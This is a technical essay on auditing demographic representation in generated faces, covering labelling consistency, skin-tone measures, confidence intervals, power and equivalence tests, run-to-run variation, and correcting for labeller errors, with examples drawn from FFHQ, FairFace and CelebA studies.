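Even the full FFHQ comes in several versions. NVIDIA offers a standard split of 60,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for validation, but trained the original StyleGAN on all 70,000. An "unaligned" version leaves faces at their original angle and shifts the crop at random. It shows the same people as the aligned one, but cropping can change how viewers label them. Jain and colleagues noticed that their detector often cut off ears, necks and hair, which they considered essential for recognising gender, so they widened the crop. NVIDIA also removes people's photographs from the dataset at their request, so a copy downloaded today may not match the one used to train a network years ago.

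### Labelling the baseline and the output in the same way

A generator's output should be compared with the images the network actually received, after all filtering, cropping and rebalancing, and the same labeller should judge both sets. Estimates for FFHQ show how much using the same labeller matters. Pries and colleagues' software labelled 57.19% of faces in untruncated StyleGAN2 output white and 5.52% Black. StyleGAN2 would seem to have lost 12 points of white share if the baseline were the crowd workers' estimate that FFHQ is 69% white, and almost half of its Black faces if it were Huber and colleagues' estimate that FFHQ is 10.70% Black. When the same software labelled both FFHQ and the output, the white share was about half a point lower in the output and the Black share about half a point higher.

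Maluleke and colleagues' experiments only partly meet this standard. For FFHQ, the same crowd workers labelled the photographs and the generated faces. For the three generators trained on FairFace, the training shares of 20%, 50% and 80% come from FairFace's own labels, while the generated shares come from the study's workers. Those workers might have found different shares if they had labelled the training images too. The close match between the training and generated shares is still good evidence against a large gap, because errors in the two sets of labels would have to offset a real loss in all three cases.

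Labellers should also use the same rule for unclassifiable images in the training data and the generated output. Pries and colleagues' face detector missed far fewer faces in the truncated output than in FFHQ, and the images it missed often showed hats, glasses, turned heads or young children. Part of the measured difference between FFHQ and the truncated output may therefore come from these missed faces.

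### Audits without a training baseline

Generated faces can be demographically skewed because the training data doesn't represent the population or because the generator doesn't represent its training data. An audit of the output alone cannot distinguish these causes. In *Analyzing demographic bias in artificially generated facial pictures*, Salminen, Jung and colleagues (2020) generated 10,000 faces with a then state-of-the-art method and found a skew toward young people, especially white women. According to a summary from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, they wanted to know whether such faces could illustrate personas, the fictional user profiles that designers work with.

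A designer who took these faces at random would get too many young white women, whatever the cause. But the finding does not show that the generator worsened an imbalance in its training data. If the training photographs were like FFHQ, where young faces greatly outnumber old ones and white women are over a quarter of one informal sample, a generator that reproduced their mix would have a similar skew. Truncation could also produce the skew, since StyleGAN2's average face is young and white and leans female. Telling these explanations apart would require each group's share of the training data and the sampling settings.

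The 2026 audit by Wei and colleagues has a more explicit baseline, but it is the world's population. They generated 1,000 faces with each of eight text-to-image models for a neutral prompt and for each of six emotions. With the neutral prompt, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces from six models. Four models produced mostly men, and two produced women more than 80% of the time. Young Black women averaged 1.3% of the output, against an expected 5.27%, and four models produced none at all. (Wei and colleagues got 5.27% by multiplying the world shares of people who are young, female and Black. This is probably too low, because the population of sub-Saharan Africa is younger than average.)

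These results are strong evidence that the models do not depict the world's population. Wei and colleagues suggest in their discussion that such models tend to amplify the imbalances in their data, but these results are not evidence of that. When they compared the same output from the four Western models with the populations of the United States and Europe instead of the world, the excess of white faces shrank. The excess of young adults remained with either reference, so it is the more robust finding about populations, but the models could still be faithfully copying training images in which most people are young adults.

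Wei and colleagues also used each model's neutral output as a baseline for its emotional output. On average, the white share rose from 49.0% with the neutral prompt to 81.4% when the prompt asked for a disgusted person. Because the model stays the same, this comparison isolates the effect of one word, much as comparing truncation settings does for a GAN. But it does not measure a representation gap either, because the training images with captions about disgust may also show mostly white people. For a text-to-image model, the relevant training share is a group's share of the images whose captions resemble the prompt, which is much harder to establish than its share of a fixed set of faces.

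An even mix in the output can be just as misleading. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue et al., 2025) describes a commercial set of 10,000 GAN faces with almost equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic or Latino people. The makers adjusted the generator's settings to produce this even mix, so it doesn't show whether the network reproduced the mix in its training data.

### Race, skin tone, sex and age

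The categories also need to match. Maluleke and colleagues used three racial categories, Wei and colleagues four, Pries and colleagues' software six and FairFace seven. A Latino share from one study can't be compared with results from another that merges Latino faces into "other". Age bands cause the same problem. *Custom Structure Preservation in Face Aging* (2022) lists ten hand-labelled bands for FFHQ, but the last two are 50–69 and 70 or over, so they can't provide a training share for people aged 60 or over, the group that Wei and colleagues counted and that DiscoFaceGAN appeared to lose.

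Some researchers measure skin tone instead of race. The most common scale, the Fitzpatrick skin type, has six types, from skin that always burns in the sun to skin that never does. It originally had four types, all for white people's skin, and later gained two for brown and darker skin (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023, *Beyond Skin Tone*). A photograph doesn't show how skin reacts to the sun, so labellers guess the type from skin colour. The newer Monk Skin Tone scale has ten levels and was designed to cover a wider range of people.

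The *individual typology angle* (ITA) replaces the labeller's eye with a formula:

ITA = arctan((*L*\* − 50) / *b*\*) × 180°/π

Here *L*\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and *b*\* runs from blue to yellow. One common rule classes skin with an angle above 28° as light and the rest as dark. The formula avoids disagreement between labellers but is sensitive to lighting. Suppose a face has an *L*\* of 65 and a *b*\* of 18 in good light. Its angle is about 40°, so it counts as light. If a shadow lowers *L*\* to 57 and leaves *b*\* unchanged, the angle falls to about 21° and the face counts as dark.

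*WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which adds demographic labels to a large set of photographs, includes two pictures of Barack Obama in which his skin tone differs because of the lighting. *WIDER-FAIR* gives this as a reason to label ethnicity rather than skin tone. Kärkkäinen and Joo make the same objection to skin colour and add that ITA cannot separate East Asian from white faces in FairFace.

Lighting need not distort a representation gap if it varies in the same way in the training photographs and the generated images. But a generator that made its images slightly brighter would appear to under-represent dark-skinned people even if it produced them in the same proportion as the training data. The effect could be large if many faces lie near the boundary between light and dark skin tones. In *AI-Face* (2024), a collection of real and generated faces labelled with numbered skin tones, two neighbouring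 tones account for 66% of the images, so moving the boundary by one tone could reclassify a third of the faces.

Thong and colleagues argue that lightness alone is not enough, because skin also varies from red to yellow. They add the hue angle:

*h*\* = arctan(*b*\* / *a*\*)

where *a*\* runs from green to red. They count skin as light if *L*\* is above 60, and as yellow if *h*\* is above 55°. By these rules, 74% of CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 photographs from CelebA, and 66% of FFHQ have light skin. They then measured 10,000 faces from each of two generators trained on FFHQ, StyleGAN3 and a diffusion model called P2:

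| Skin colour | FFHQ | StyleGAN3 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and red | 52.82% | 53.05% | 53.29% |
| Light and yellow | 13.44% | 13.46% | 12.01% |
| Dark and red | 29.06% | 28.71% | 30.08% |
| Dark and yellow | 4.68% | 4.78% | 4.62% |

This is a proper comparison with the training data, and StyleGAN3 reproduced all four shares almost exactly. That counts against the inference that its discriminator's low scores for darker faces lead it to generate too few of them. The evidence is limited because the boundary at 60 puts a third of FFHQ in the dark category, far more than the 4% or 5% of faces that most labellers perceive as Black. Losing all the Black faces would have lowered the dark share noticeably, to about 30%, but losing a quarter of them would have lowered it by less than one percentage point. P2 slightly increased the excess of red skin, as Thong and colleagues note, but it also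 produced a slightly larger share of dark faces than FFHQ contains.

### How far labellers agree

People agree more about some of these categories than others. Jain and colleagues measured agreement in their 2018 study with Fleiss's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

*P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of workers, and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means workers agreed no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa was 0.765 for masculine or feminine features but only 0.326 for white or non-white skin. The apparent loss of non-white faces in that study therefore rests on much less consistent labels than the apparent loss of feminine faces. Workers also agreed more about real faces than about generated ones, so using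 the same labeller for both does not guarantee the same errors.

The 76% agreement between Maluleke and colleagues' workers and FairFace's labels isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.326, because the percentage includes agreement by chance. Two labellers who each called 90% of faces white at random would agree 82% of the time and have a kappa of 0. Overall agreement is also a poor measure of agreement about a small group. If one labeller calls 4% of faces Black, and a second labels half of those differently but agrees on every other face, they still agree on 98% of all faces, although the first finds a Black share twice as large as the second does.

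## How many images a comparison needs

Even with perfect labels, a group's share varies slightly from one sample of faces to the next. This sampling error severely limits what a comparison can show about small groups. With 1,000 training images and 1,000 generated ones, a researcher could easily detect that a group making up 4% of the training set had disappeared, but would usually miss a fall from 4% to 3%. The calculations below assume perfect labels. Real labels also contain errors, which larger samples do not remove.

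### The error in a single share

Suppose that a group makes up a fraction *p* of a generator's output and that a researcher draws *n* faces at random. The group's share of the sample will typically miss *p* by about one *standard error*:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

In about 95% of samples, a group's measured share falls within 1.96 standard errors of its true share. If a group makes up 4% of a generator's output, the standard error for a sample of 1,000 faces is 0.62 percentage points, so the measured share would usually fall between 2.8% and 5.2%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many images.

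The precision of a small group's estimated share depends mainly on how many of its faces appear in the sample. The standard error is roughly the share divided by the square root of that count, so it is about 16% of the share with 40 faces and 5% with 400. A single margin of error for a whole study can hide this. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an audit of a huge collection of web images, examined 37,331 faces from the collection's English-language part and gives a worst-case margin of ±0.51 points, which applies to a group that makes up half of the faces. For a group at 0.5%, the margin is only ±0.07 points, but that is a seventh of the group's share. The formula also assumes a random sample, but the auditors could retrieve fewer than half of the roughly one million images they had selected.

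### Intervals for small shares

The textbook 95% interval, called the *Wald interval*, puts the sample's own share *p̂* into the formula for the standard error:

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*)

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this interval often contains the true share much less than 95% of the time. For example, if the true share is 0.5%, the interval contains it in 94.5% of samples of 591 images but in only 79.2% of samples of 592.

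The sudden drop comes from samples with exactly one case, which make up about 15% of samples of this size. The interval from such a sample ends just above 0.5% with 591 images and just below it with 592, so the intervals from all of these samples start to miss the true share at once. They miss it because a sample with too few cases underestimates both the share and its standard error. A sample with no cases gives an interval from 0% to 0%, however few images it contains.

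The *Wilson interval* avoids this by asking which true shares are compatible with the sample, using the standard error that each of those shares would imply. With *X* cases in *n* images and *z* = 1.96, it is

(*X* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± [*z*√*n* / (*n* + *z*²)] × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/(4*n*))

The centre of the Wilson interval is close to the share you get after adding two cases and two non-cases to the sample. In the 2020 experiment on engineers' faces, two of 150 DCGAN images showed non-white faces. The Wald interval for that share runs from −0.5% to 3.2%, which includes impossible negative values, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 4.7%. Brown and colleagues found that in large samples with at least five expected cases, the Wilson interval's coverage never falls below about 93.6%, while the Wald interval's can fall to 87.0%.

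If a group makes up a share *p* of a generator's output, the probability of finding nobody from the group in *n* images is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A researcher who finds none in 1,000 images can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below about 0.3%. Four of the text-to-image models that Wei and colleagues audited produced no young Black women among 1,000 faces, but each may still produce up to about three per thousand.

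### Images needed to detect a loss

The usual way to compare two shares is the two-proportion test. It divides the difference between them by the standard error that the difference would have if the true shares were equal:

*z* = (*p̂*<sub>1</sub> − *p̂*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>))

Here *p̄* is the group's share of the two samples combined. A *z* beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With 40 faces from the group among 1,000 training images and 30 among 1,000 generated ones, *z* is 1.22 and the *p*-value is 0.22. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in more than a fifth of such comparisons.

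Before collecting images, a researcher can calculate how many the test needs. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a gap of a stated size if the gap exists. For 80% power at the 5% level, with equal numbers of training and generated images, each set needs

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

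where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are now the true shares and *p̄* is their average. For a fall from 4% to 3%, the bracket equals 0.728. Its square is 0.530, and dividing by 0.01² gives about 5,300 images per set.

If the training share is known exactly, only the generated share has sampling error, and the requirement drops to

*n* = [1.96 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) + 0.84 √(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

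| Training share → generated share | Relative loss | Images per set, both shares estimated | Generated images, training share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% → 2% | 50% | 1,141 | 630 |
| 4% → 3% | 25% | 5,301 | 2,785 |
| 20% → 15% | 25% | 906 | 471 |
| 20% → 18% | 10% | 6,039 | 3,066 |
| 1% → 0.75% | 25% | 21,784 | 11,460 |

Rarer groups need far more images for the same relative loss. For 90% power instead of 80%, the numbers rise by about a third.

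Generating more faces cannot make up for an imprecise estimate of a group's share of the training set. If that share is estimated at 4% from 1,000 labelled photographs, a researcher has less than an even chance of detecting a fall to 3% among the generated faces, however many they generate. Labelling the rest of the training set would help more than generating another million faces.

The same formula can be used to check claims that a group is too rare to study. In their work on diffusion models, Hakemi and colleagues did not report results for blond men, who make up 0.86% of CelebA, because a meaningful result "required generating millions of samples". But about 3,000 generated images would be enough to detect the loss of half of the group, and about 13,300 the loss of a quarter. Only a loss as small as about 3% would require a million. In their deepest model, the share of all men fell by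 31%. If the share of blond men had fallen by the same proportion, the 10,000 images they generated would probably have been enough to detect it, given accurate labels.

*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes measuring bias in classifiers' error rates by the sample size needed to detect it, with a smaller sample meaning a more serious bias. This would work poorly for representation gaps. Detecting a fall from 20% to 18% takes about as many images as detecting a fall from 4% to 3%, so the two would count as about equally serious, although the first removes a tenth of the group and the second a quarter.

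### What the published comparisons could detect

For FFHQ, Maluleke and colleagues used samples of 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated faces. Samples of this size have only about a 23% chance of detecting a fall in a group's share from 4% to 3%.

The intervals that Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues give in their *Supplementary Material* make the FFHQ result look more precise than it is. They are Wald intervals computed over the faces labelled Black or white, and their widths imply that the FFHQ generator's output contained about 700 such faces. For the Black share of 5.7%, a Wilson interval would run from about 4.2% to 7.7% instead of 4.0% to 7.4%. More importantly, both intervals treat the training share of 5.5% as exact, although it is an estimate from about 40 Black faces. Allowing for the error in both shares, the 95% interval for the representation gap runs from about −2.1 to +2.6 points,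 so the generator could have reduced the Black share by more than a third or increased it by nearly half.

The FairFace comparisons are much more informative because the minority was larger and the researchers set the training share themselves. With about 660 usable faces, the test on the 20% Black mix had an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15.8%, but only about a 24% chance of detecting a fall to 18%. Sampling error therefore can't explain why this result differs from DCGAN's apparent fall from 20% to 6.67%.

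The DCGAN results vary in strength. Jain and colleagues published no significance test for the 2018 experiment. Workers found feminine features in 10 of 60 real faces and 3 of 59 generated ones. The two-proportion test gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.043, but it relies on an approximation that is poor for counts this small. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. If the 13 feminine faces were shuffled randomly among all 119, ten or more would land among the 60 real faces 4.0% of the time. Including splits in the other direction that are at least as unlikely gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.075, so the loss of feminine faces isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level. For non-white faces, which fell from 17 of 55 to 8 of 59, the exact two-sided *p*-value is 0.040.

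For the 2020 experiment, Jain and colleagues published one-tailed tests, which look only for a loss. The shares correspond to whole numbers of faces among 50 real and 150 generated images, so it is possible to repeat the calculations:

| Comparison | Real faces | Generated faces | Published *p* | Same test, recomputed | Exact test, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, feminine | 10 of 50 | 10 of 150 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 0.012 |
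| DCGAN, non-white | 12 of 50 | 2 of 150 | 0.000000027 | 0.000000027 | 0.0000012 |
| ProGAN, non-white | 12 of 50 | 17 of 150 | 0.00105 | 0.014 | 0.037 |

Recalculating the p-values gives the published results for both DCGAN tests, but the correct ProGAN p-value is about 13 times as large as the published one. ProGAN's loss of non-white faces is still significant when tested alone, though the evidence is much weaker than Jain and colleagues reported.

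Jain and colleagues published a *p*-value that errs in the opposite direction, by being too high. They used software to label 5,000 real and 5,000 ProGAN images, and the female share fell from 16.5% in the real images to 14.8% in the generated ones. They call this fall significant but give a *p*-value of 0.09, which is not significant at the 5% level. Recomputing the test gives about 0.01, so the published number may be missing a zero after the decimal point. The fall is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it is only about a tenth of the original female share.

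### Showing that a generator preserved a share

Maluleke and colleagues concluded that their generators "successfully preserve" the training mix because each training share lay inside the 95% interval for the generated share. Their data are compatible with preservation, but for FFHQ they are also compatible with a substantial drop in a group's share.

Halsey (2025) notes in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that around half of scientific papers mistakenly treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. If the data are unsurprising, the shares may be equal, or the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. *Statistical significance and its critics* similarly notes that a test may have little chance of producing a significant result even when a meaningful effect exists.

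An *equivalence test* can support a claim of preservation. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and one to rule out a gain that large. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the gap is smaller than the margin. Equivalently, the researcher can check that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin in both directions.

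Suppose that the margin is a quarter of the training share. For the generator trained on 20% Black faces, this is ±5 points. The measured gap is +0.7 points with a standard error of 1.58. The test against a five-point loss gives *z* = (0.7 + 5)/1.58 = 3.6, and the test against a five-point gain gives *z* = (5 − 0.7)/1.58 = 2.7. Both exceed the required 1.645. Applying the same relative margin to other results from Maluleke and colleagues gives:

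| Minority | Training share | Estimated gap | 90% interval for the gap | Margin | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, FairFace 20% Black mix | 20% | +0.7 | −1.9 to +3.3 | ±5 | Yes |
| White, FairFace 80% Black mix | 20% | +1.6 | −1.0 to +4.2 | ±5 | Yes |
| Black, FFHQ | 5.5% | +0.2 | −1.7 to +2.2 | ±1.4 | Not shown |

So the FairFace results support preservation to within a quarter of the minority's share, at least among the faces that workers could classify. They would not support a stricter margin of a tenth, because both intervals extend beyond +2 points. These tests are an illustration, because Maluleke and colleagues chose no margin in advance, and a researcher who picks one after seeing the data can always find one that the data satisfy.

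An equivalence test, which checks whether a generator preserves a group's share to within a set margin, needs more images than a test for a loss of that size. For a 4% share and a margin of one percentage point, an equivalence test with 80% power when the true gap is zero needs about 3,300 generated images if the training share is known. If the training share has to be estimated, the test needs about 6,600 generated images and the same number of training images.

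Halsey also describes the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the data are under two specific hypotheses. Suppose that FFHQ's Black share is 4% and that 40 of 1,000 generated faces are Black. This result is about 4.8 times as probable if the generator's true share is 4% as if it is 3%. A common benchmark for moderately strong evidence is a ratio of 8, so 1,000 images would favour preservation only weakly, even if their Black share matched the training share exactly.

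Very large samples create the opposite problem, because gaps too small to matter become statistically significant. In Pries and colleagues' large counts of faces, the Black share rose from 5.09% in FFHQ to 5.52% in untruncated StyleGAN2 output. That rise is more than three standard errors but well within a margin of a quarter of the group's share. The fall in the Indian share is well outside its own margin, set the same way.

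### Many groups and intersections

With several groups, a researcher can test the whole mix at once. The chi-square test compares the number of generated faces observed in each group, *O*, with the number expected from the training shares, *E*:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

If 1,000 generated faces had exactly the shares of six racial groups that Pries and colleagues found for StyleGAN2, the statistic would be 4.8, well below the 11.1 needed for significance with six groups. With 10,000 faces it would be 48, which is very strong evidence of a difference. Almost four-fifths of the statistic comes from the Indian group, which has 10 faces per thousand where the training share predicts 18. The test shows only that the mix changed, so a researcher has to look at each group's contribution to find out which groups changed.

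This version of the test requires independent samples. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), one model describes each image and another redraws it from the description, so each original is paired with a copy. The study therefore uses the Stuart–Maxwell test, which accounts for the pairing when comparing the mix of groups in the two sets. That test would also suit a truncation experiment that used the same random inputs at every setting, but not a comparison of training photographs with generated faces, which have no natural pairs.

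*Total variation distance* measures a change in the mix as half the sum of the absolute changes in the groups' shares. It equals the fraction of faces that would have to change group to make the two mixes identical. For the StyleGAN2 counts, the distance is only 1.5 points, even though the Indian group lost 45% of its share. A group with 4% of the training data could vanish and add only four points.

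Chance also inflates this measure, because absolute differences can't cancel out. Even if a generator reproduced the six-group FFHQ mix perfectly, samples of 1,000 faces would show an average distance of about 2.2 points, and samples of 10,000 would show 0.7. Wei and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their distances by bootstrapping (repeatedly drawing new samples from the original one). Almost all of their 95% intervals were less than three points wide, which is precise enough for the large differences they report but not for a gap of one or two points in a small group. A narrow interval also doesn't remove the upward bias.

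Zhang and colleagues used a similar measure, the average absolute shift across attributes. To check how much of it was due to chance, they compared subsets of 10,000 real validation images with the full validation set. These shifts were much smaller than those in the generated images, so sampling error can't explain the overall result. It could still account for a noticeable part of the smallest shifts. The average shift was as low as 0.71 points for attributes that the classifier could separate clearly. An attribute found in 10% of faces would show an average shift of about 0.24 points in 10,000 generated images even if the generator matched that rate exactly.

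Testing intersections, such as older Asian women, multiplies the number of comparisons. Two sexes, seven racial groups and five age bands make 70 combinations. In 10,000 generated faces, the average combination would have 143 images, and many would have far fewer. If a researcher tested each combination at the 5% level, an average of three or four would appear to have changed in share by chance, even if the generator matched the training data perfectly.

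The *Bonferroni correction* prevents most such false alarms by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 70 tests, a *p*-value must be below 0.0007 to count as significant. Detecting a fall from a known 4% to 3% then takes about 6,500 generated images instead of about 2,800. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 2 × 0.05/*m*, and so on, where *m* is the number of tests. It then treats every result up to the last one that passes as significant. This limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the significant results to 5%, rather than limiting the chance of even one false alarm.

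The choice between Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg matters for Jain and colleagues' 2020 experiment, in which workers' labels gave four comparisons (two GANs, each tested for feminine and non-white faces). Both DCGAN results pass under either method, but the corrected ProGAN p-value of 0.014 passes only under Benjamini–Hochberg. It is just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125, but as the third-smallest of the four p-values, it only has to be below 0.0375 under Benjamini–Hochberg.

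### Why one trained network is not enough

All the calculations so far concern a single trained network. A researcher who generates a million faces from it will know the group's share of that network's output almost exactly. But training starts from random values and presents the photographs in a random order, so a second network trained on the same data may produce a different share. Generating more images from the first network won't show how large that difference is.

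Suppose that a researcher trains *k* networks and labels *m* faces from each, and that the true share varies between networks with standard deviation σ. The variance of the average share is

σ²/*k* + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*km*)

Generating more images from each network reduces sampling error but not the variation between training runs. If a group's share averages 4% across training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, one network with 100,000 images gives a standard error of 0.50 points, nearly all of it from training variation. Five networks with 2,000 images each give a standard error of 0.30 points, using a tenth as many images in total.

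Results can vary widely between training runs. In one of Kenfack and colleagues' experiments, ten GANs trained on the same evenly split digits favoured different halves of the data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six speech-recognition training runs that differed only in their random seed. For Black speakers, the group the models served worst, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval from a single run. A researcher who trained only one model would therefore have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

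In other cases the variation is small. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-image models on data with different proportions of unsafe images and measured how often each model produced unsafe pictures. When they repeated three conditions with a second seed, the rates differed by at most 0.4 points, about what sampling error alone could produce with 10,000 images per model. Zhang and colleagues trained with three seeds on CelebA and found that attribute shares differed during training but generally converged, and they then used one seed for their other experiments. Their finding that BigGAN shifts attributes more than a diffusion model therefore appears to rest on a single BigGAN run. Stability in diffusion models does not guarantee stability in GANs.

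Maluleke and colleagues' three FairFace generators, one for each mix, provide some indirect evidence of how much group shares vary between runs. The gaps in the Black share were +0.7, +1.3 and −1.6 points. Sampling error alone would produce about this much spread, so there is no sign that StyleGAN2-ADA's shares vary greatly. But this comparison could easily miss a variation of about a point, which would matter for a group with a 4% share.

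In 2020, Jain and colleagues trained three networks of each kind but pooled the 150 generated faces and tested them as if they had come from one network. The pooled figures don't show whether the shares differed between networks, but if they did, the true *p*-values are larger than those in the table above.

A better analysis treats each trained network as one observation. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) does this when comparing methods for generating medical images of demographic combinations withheld from training. It uses three independently trained models per method and calculates its intervals from the differences between models. When it repeats the analysis with a different image-quality measure, both intervals for the new method's average advantage include zero.

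Three networks are usually too few for a precise estimate, because it is hard to tell from three results how much networks vary. If the measured shares have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the 95% interval for their average is ±1.24 points with three networks, ±0.62 with five and ±0.36 with ten. So if a group makes up 4% of the training data and averages exactly 4% across three networks, the interval still includes a typical loss of one point. It would take five networks to rule out a loss of that size.

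## How labelling errors create or hide a gap

A larger sample does not lower the rate of labelling errors. If a group makes up 4% of the training data and the software wrongly assigns 2% of all other faces to it, these errors can hide a drop to 3% among the generated faces, or show a drop where there is none. The effect depends largely on whether the software makes the same mistakes on training photographs and generated faces.

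### Why image-quality scores cannot replace labels

If a score could reveal a changed mix without labels, researchers could avoid labelling errors altogether. The usual candidate is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network that learned to recognise everyday objects converts each image into a list of features. As *F?D* (2023) explains, FID treats the features of each set of images as a multivariate normal distribution and measures the distance between the two distributions:

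FID = |μ<sub>r</sub> − μ<sub>g</sub>|² + Tr(*C*<sub>r</sub> + *C*<sub>g</sub> − 2(*C*<sub>r</sub>*C*<sub>g</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>)

Here μ is the average of the features and *C* is their covariance, for real (r) and generated (g) images. The three FairFace generators of Maluleke and colleagues had FIDs of 5.60, 5.63 and 5.68, although the Black share of their output ranged from about 20% to about 80%. FID compares a generator's output with training images, and all three generators appear to have kept their training mix, so the similar scores do not show that FID missed a gap. But nobody could tell from these scores which mix a generator was producing.

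FID also responds weakly to small changes in the mix. Suppose a group's average features differ from everyone else's by *d*. If the group's share falls by δ, the average over all images moves by δ*d*, which adds δ²|*d*|² to the first term. A loss of one percentage point therefore adds only a hundredth as much as a loss of ten points. For small changes, the covariance term also grows with δ².

Scores such as FID can miss a large loss of variety. In *A Systematic Study on Quantifying Bias in GAN-Augmented Data*, Liu (2023) used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, removing one kind at a time and recalculating FID and two other scores. None of the three showed any loss of variety until at least six of the ten kinds were gone. Losses may be even harder to detect in faces. According to *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), FID on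 FFHQ is most sensitive to areas outside the face, and the network used to compute it tends to pick out accessories such as bow ties.

Good image-quality scores don't guarantee a stable mix of attributes. When Zhang and colleagues trained diffusion models on CelebA, the scores levelled off after about 300,000 steps, but attribute shares kept fluctuating. To find a gap for a particular group, a person or a classifier has to label the faces.

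### How errors change a measured share

A labeller can make two kinds of mistake. *Sensitivity*, *Se*, is the fraction of a group's members that the labeller recognises, and *specificity*, *Sp*, is the fraction of outsiders that it correctly leaves out. If the group's true share is *p*, the measured share *m* combines the members it recognises with the outsiders it wrongly includes:

*m* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

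Suppose a labeller has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and 400 of 10,000 faces belong to the group. The labeller correctly identifies 380 of the 400 members but also counts 192 of the 9,600 other faces as members, for a total of 572. The measured share is therefore 5.7% instead of 4%, and a third of the faces counted don't belong to the group. Raising specificity to 99% halves the number of false positives and lowers the measured share to 4.8%.

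For a small group, specificity affects the measured share far more than sensitivity does, because most faces are outside the group and could be wrongly counted in it. At a true share of 4%, a one-point change in specificity moves the measured share by 0.96 points, while a one-point change in sensitivity moves it by only 0.04. Specificity also sets a floor on the measured share, so a labeller with 98% specificity would still report 2% if the generator stopped producing the group.

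Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these rates. About 4.3% of CelebA's validation photographs show pale skin. Zhang and colleagues' classifier was 96.4% accurate for this attribute, yet it missed 40% of the pale faces, and 42% of the faces it labelled pale were not. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so its estimate of the share of pale faces was about right. If a generator produced no pale faces, the same classifier would still label about 1.9% of the generated faces pale.

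The researchers also tested Llama 3.2-Vision, a general-purpose model with 11 billion parameters, without training it for the task. Its accuracy for pale skin was below 70%, an error of more than 30 percentage points. Missed pale faces could account for at most 4.3 of those points, so the model must have labelled more than a quarter of the other faces as pale.

If a researcher knows the sensitivity and specificity, rearranging the formula recovers the true share:

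*p* = (*m* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With a measured share of 5.72% and the rates above, it gives (0.0572 − 0.02)/0.93 = 4%. With a measured share of 1.8%, it gives a negative number, which usually means the assumed specificity is too low or the sample is too small.

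With three or more groups, the same correction requires solving a set of linear equations for the true shares. The coefficients are the rates at which the labeller gives each label to faces from each group. When the labeller often confuses two groups, as it might Latino and Middle Eastern faces, small errors in these rates cause large errors in the estimated shares.

### A test on hand-labelled GAN faces

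Teo and colleagues tested how much these errors matter for real generators. They used the published versions of StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, a GAN with transformer layers, both trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 high-resolution photographs from CelebA. Crowd workers labelled about 9,000 faces from each GAN by sex and by whether the hair was black, with four workers judging each face. The researchers discarded the roughly 3% of faces that workers found unidentifiable and treated the majority label as the truth for the rest.

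They then drew 30 batches of 400 faces from each labelled set and ran four standard image classifiers on them. In a supplementary test they added CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. By the workers' labels, 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces were female:

| Classifier | Female faces recognised | Male faces recognised | Measured female share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
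| CLIP | 99.8% | 97.5% | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 63.4% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 63.6% |

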